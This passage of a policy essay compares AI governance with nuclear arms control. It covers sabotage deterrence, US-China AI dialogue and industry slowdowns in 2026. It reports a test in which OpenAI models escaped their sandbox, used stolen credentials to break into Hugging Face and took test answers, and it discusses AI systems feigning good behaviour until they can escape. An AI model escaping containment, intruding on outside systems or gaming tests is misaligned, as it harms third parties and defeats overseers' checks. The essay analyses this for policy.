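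Sabotage might only cause delay. MIRI points to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from a saved copy. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

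Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the probability of each step in the chain, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He then gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

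0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one person's guesses, but they show how a plan can look plausible at every step and still probably fail.

Failure could mean war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might attack on a misreading. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Better security might make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if developers learned to block cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

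Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They recommend agreed steps of escalation and constant communication to reduce them. They are right that a frightened state might attack no matter which doctrine its rivals had adopted. But MAIM also calls for states to leave their AI projects open to attack, which is a drawback of the doctrine itself. Delaney says this could include putting data centres in remote places and choosing not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. The same weaknesses would make it easier to steal model weights, which nonproliferation is supposed to prevent.

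Mazarr, at RAND, would instead hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by attacking it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, draw on the Cold War too, but the lesson they take from it is the value of being able to survive whatever a rival does. Both approaches would lower the temptation to strike first, but neither would help stop a developer from losing control of its own system.

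Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted MAIM. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that in September China's state security minister described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, which falls well short of threatening to sabotage it. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but they worry an American race could change that.

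Hendrycks and Khoja ultimately want inspections, and see the threat of sabotage as a way to get them, since states will be reluctant to open their laboratories without a strong reason. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to see inside a rival's project before it can make a precise threat. Iran's example is also discouraging, since the country gave inspectors less access after it was bombed than before.

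## Building a regime without a single demonstrated catastrophe

The diplomats who first negotiated over nuclear inspections had an obvious reason to do so, since they all knew that one weapon had killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima on a single morning in August 1945. Critics of the nuclear template say that AI has given governments no comparable reason. Its harms build up gradually and usually have several possible causes. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write to his victims, the police record it as fraud. After an attack takes down a hospital's network, investigators may never learn whether the attacker used a model.

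### What a detonation does for diplomats

A nuclear explosion proves that the danger is real, shows who has the weapon, and can create the political will to act. These effects can occur separately, though critics tend to treat them as one.

Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked as its owners intended, which made other governments want one. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a committee under his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to speed up the Soviet project. An AI disaster could have the same effect if it looked like a display of power, for instance if one country used AI to disable another's air defences. A disaster in which an AI system acted against its developer would be a much better argument for restraint. So a catastrophe could convince everyone that AI is dangerous and still leave the successor view unproven.

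Nuclear explosions are also hard to hide. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected the debris within days. The NPT could therefore use a test to define a nuclear-weapon state. This marker is imperfect, since South Africa never tested its bombs and Israel has never acknowledged a test. AI developers mark their progress by releasing models, but they can keep their strongest systems private, and a finished training run can't be detected from the air.

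Political will to restrict AI can exist without a catastrophe. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of what the model might help people do. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Officials acted on their assessment of the models' capabilities, before anyone had shown serious harm. But restricting American companies, which the government has authority over, takes much less political will than a treaty with a rival.

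### Twenty-three years from Hiroshima to the treaty

A visible catastrophe was not enough to produce nuclear controls in 1946, although governments moved quickly at first. In January the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. In June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating.

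Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing bombs, then agree on controls. The American plan would have left the United States as the only nuclear power while inspectors toured the Soviet Union. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The US Navy exploded two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks, and neither side changed its position. At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

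The United States and the Soviet Union both knew the bomb was dangerous, but they disagreed about who would give up an advantage first and how to verify compliance. These are also the main obstacles to an AI agreement, and even a terrible AI accident might not remove them.

The NPT opened for signature in 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. By then Britain, France and China had tested bombs too, and in October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis led fairly directly to several agreements. Urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so the two governments set up a hotline in June 1963. They signed a partial test ban that August, and Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.

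Efforts to create the NPT began before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Ireland had been proposing such a treaty since 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in December 1961, ten months before the missiles were discovered. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave both superpowers another reason to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but they spent much of the next two years arguing over whether West Germany could share control of NATO's weapons.

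The history therefore weakens the critics' claim without refuting it. Without Hiroshima, there might have been no UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and much less fear during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. But Hiroshima did not produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty by itself, because the superpowers also needed a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states. The crisis that frightened them most ended without war, so near misses can also move governments to act.

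### Waiting for proof

People who hold the successor view reply instead that the rest of the world survived Hiroshima and could learn from it. If an AI system escaped human control and could not be stopped, there might be no later chance to negotiate rules. A capable system with the goal of escaping would also have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so years without a serious failure would be weak evidence of safety.

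The force of this reply depends on how many failures would be decisive. Suppose governments will act only after three serious but survivable failures, and one serious failure in ten is decisive. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of getting all three warnings first is

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

If one in ten failures is decisive, a figure invented for this example, and governments act only after three warnings, there is a 27 percent chance that a decisive failure arrives before they act. If they act after one warning, the chance falls to 10 percent. Someone with the successor view would expect the share of decisive failures to rise as systems improve, while someone with the normal-technology view would put it near zero, in which case waiting for more evidence adds little risk.

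An argument that waiting can never disprove can justify restricting almost anything, so its advocates need other evidence. They now often rely on personal judgement. In September 2026 a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 percent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Nuclear planners also had to reason about something that has never happened, a war fought with thousands of hydrogen bombs. Fear of such a war motivated much of the arms control of the 1960s and 1970s. Planners could at least calculate its effects, because they had measured the explosions in tests and could count the missiles. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a more capable AI system will escape human control.

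Researchers could try to demonstrate the danger safely. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government to show the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They hoped this would make international control easier, but the government refused. An AI developer can stage a demonstration by tempting a model to misbehave in a sealed test environment. Sceptics can always object that the setting was artificial, although a test in July 2026 stopped being so.

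### The breach at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, two of them, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke out of the closed test environment and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and software flaws to get into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without help and reported it to the police. Nolan reports that OpenAI took days to connect the activity to its own test.

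The breach is much stronger evidence of danger than a laboratory demonstration, because the models attacked a real company that had no part in the test. But both sides can fit it into what they already believed. Someone with the normal-technology view will see a badly built enclosure that failed and ordinary security work that dealt with the result. Someone with the successor view will notice that the models overcame several barriers to reach a trivial goal, and will ask what a stronger model might do for a more important one. The models were cheating on a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to survive or seize power.

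Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did. Seismologists can estimate the size of a nuclear test from the shaking of the ground, but whether this episode crossed the company's own threshold was a matter of interpretation.

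The breach did indirectly reveal who had what capabilities. OpenAI said the prototype was for internal research only and that it had never intended to release it, but outsiders learned what it could do because it had broken into another company. The delay in tracing the attack is more worrying for any system of alerts, because during those days the victim did not know who was responsible and OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

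### What 1,200 AI workers asked for

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

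The signatories asked Washington to build the means for a later pause, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later, not an immediate pause, with an outside party to confirm that everyone was complying. Their request set no capability limit or date, and it left open who would decide to start a pause.

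The statement came soon after the breach but probably had other causes too. Anthropic had warned in June that its models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase, and that nobody had a way to control the resulting acceleration. The AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many people felt "a general sense of uneasiness" that had several sources.

Two companies went further in September. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, writing that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Both decisions were voluntary, so either company can reverse its decision. ABC News reports that Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A slowdown that includes China requires an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

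### Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

The two governments had agreed before the breach, at a summit in Beijing in May, to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued in July that the talks would show Washington more of China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it may also make Beijing careful about what it discloses.

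American and Chinese officials held their first session on AI under the trade mechanism in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to a system far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next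 session is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although China's one-page statement gave few details.

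Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to fill some of these gaps in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state media, describes a plan to discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control of a model, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

The Hugging Face breach shows why those definitions matter. If the rule had covered any model that escapes its developer's control, Washington would have had to tell Beijing, but if it had covered only harm that crossed a border, as the international convention on reporting nuclear accidents does, Washington might have had nothing to report. A 24-hour deadline would also do little to speed up reporting if the developer took days to recognise the incident as its own.

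Both governments kept pursuing their other aims alongside the dialogue. A Chinese spokesman said on 28 September that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public while his officials discussed them. In a speech on 10 November, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

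Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version would allow a general to approve an air campaign and leave AI to choose the targets. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and notes that Washington had tightened its chip controls that week.

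In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

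It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next session was scheduled for November, and neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's interview mentions a session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A government that makes an arms-control commitment accepts a stated limit on what it may build or do, and usually some way for others to check. The table compares the steps taken in 2026 with that standard.

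| Step | What it commits anyone to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing; employees made a request | Any government's promise |
| Slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Each company, for as long as it chooses | Rivals' participation and outside checks |
| US-China dialogue, September | Both governments, to exchange views | A proposed limit to negotiate over |
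| Incident channel, September | Both governments, to set up a line | Agreed triggers, deadlines and a response to silence |
| Military understanding, November | By the American account, human involvement in major operations | A joint text, definitions and a way to check |

The incident channel is the most practical of these, and its nuclear precedent is encouraging, though progress was slow. The 1963 hotline limited no weapons. In 1971 the two superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war, and they agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that the AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be the first step that restricts what anyone does with a model in peacetime.

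### What small failures build

Some people expect institutions to develop gradually in response to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. 玉渊谭天 argues that without reporting there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The history of nuclear power supports this. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities founded an institute that same year to inspect one another's plants. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

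Limits on nuclear weapons testing came more slowly. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks, but the partial test ban took nine more years.

Others expect companies and governments to treat such incidents as ordinary failures. The US Air Force had several accidents with nuclear bombs in the 1960s. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two of them, neither of which detonated. After another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968, the Air Force stopped keeping armed aircraft in the air at all times. This was a sensible fix, but it didn't change the size of the arsenal. OpenAI reacted similarly to the breach. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted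 researchers' access to it. It also stressed that the breach hadn't involved any model due for release.

Competition makes this outcome more likely. Two months after the breach, Trump was still telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

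On the normal-technology view, a society learns to use a technology safely by absorbing failures, much as airlines did by investigating crashes. On the successor view, the danger is that each successful repair leads people to expect that the next failure will be repairable too.

The nuclear record also suggests that the kind of incident affects the kind of institution that follows. Reactor accidents led to reporting rules and safety inspections. Export controls and tougher safeguards came after India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, which showed governments that another country was closer to a bomb than they had thought. The 2026 breach began inside a leading American company, and so far it has been followed by a channel for reporting incidents and calls for tools to slow the leaders. An accident of that kind gives governments much more reason to supervise the companies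 already at the frontier than to keep other countries from reaching it.
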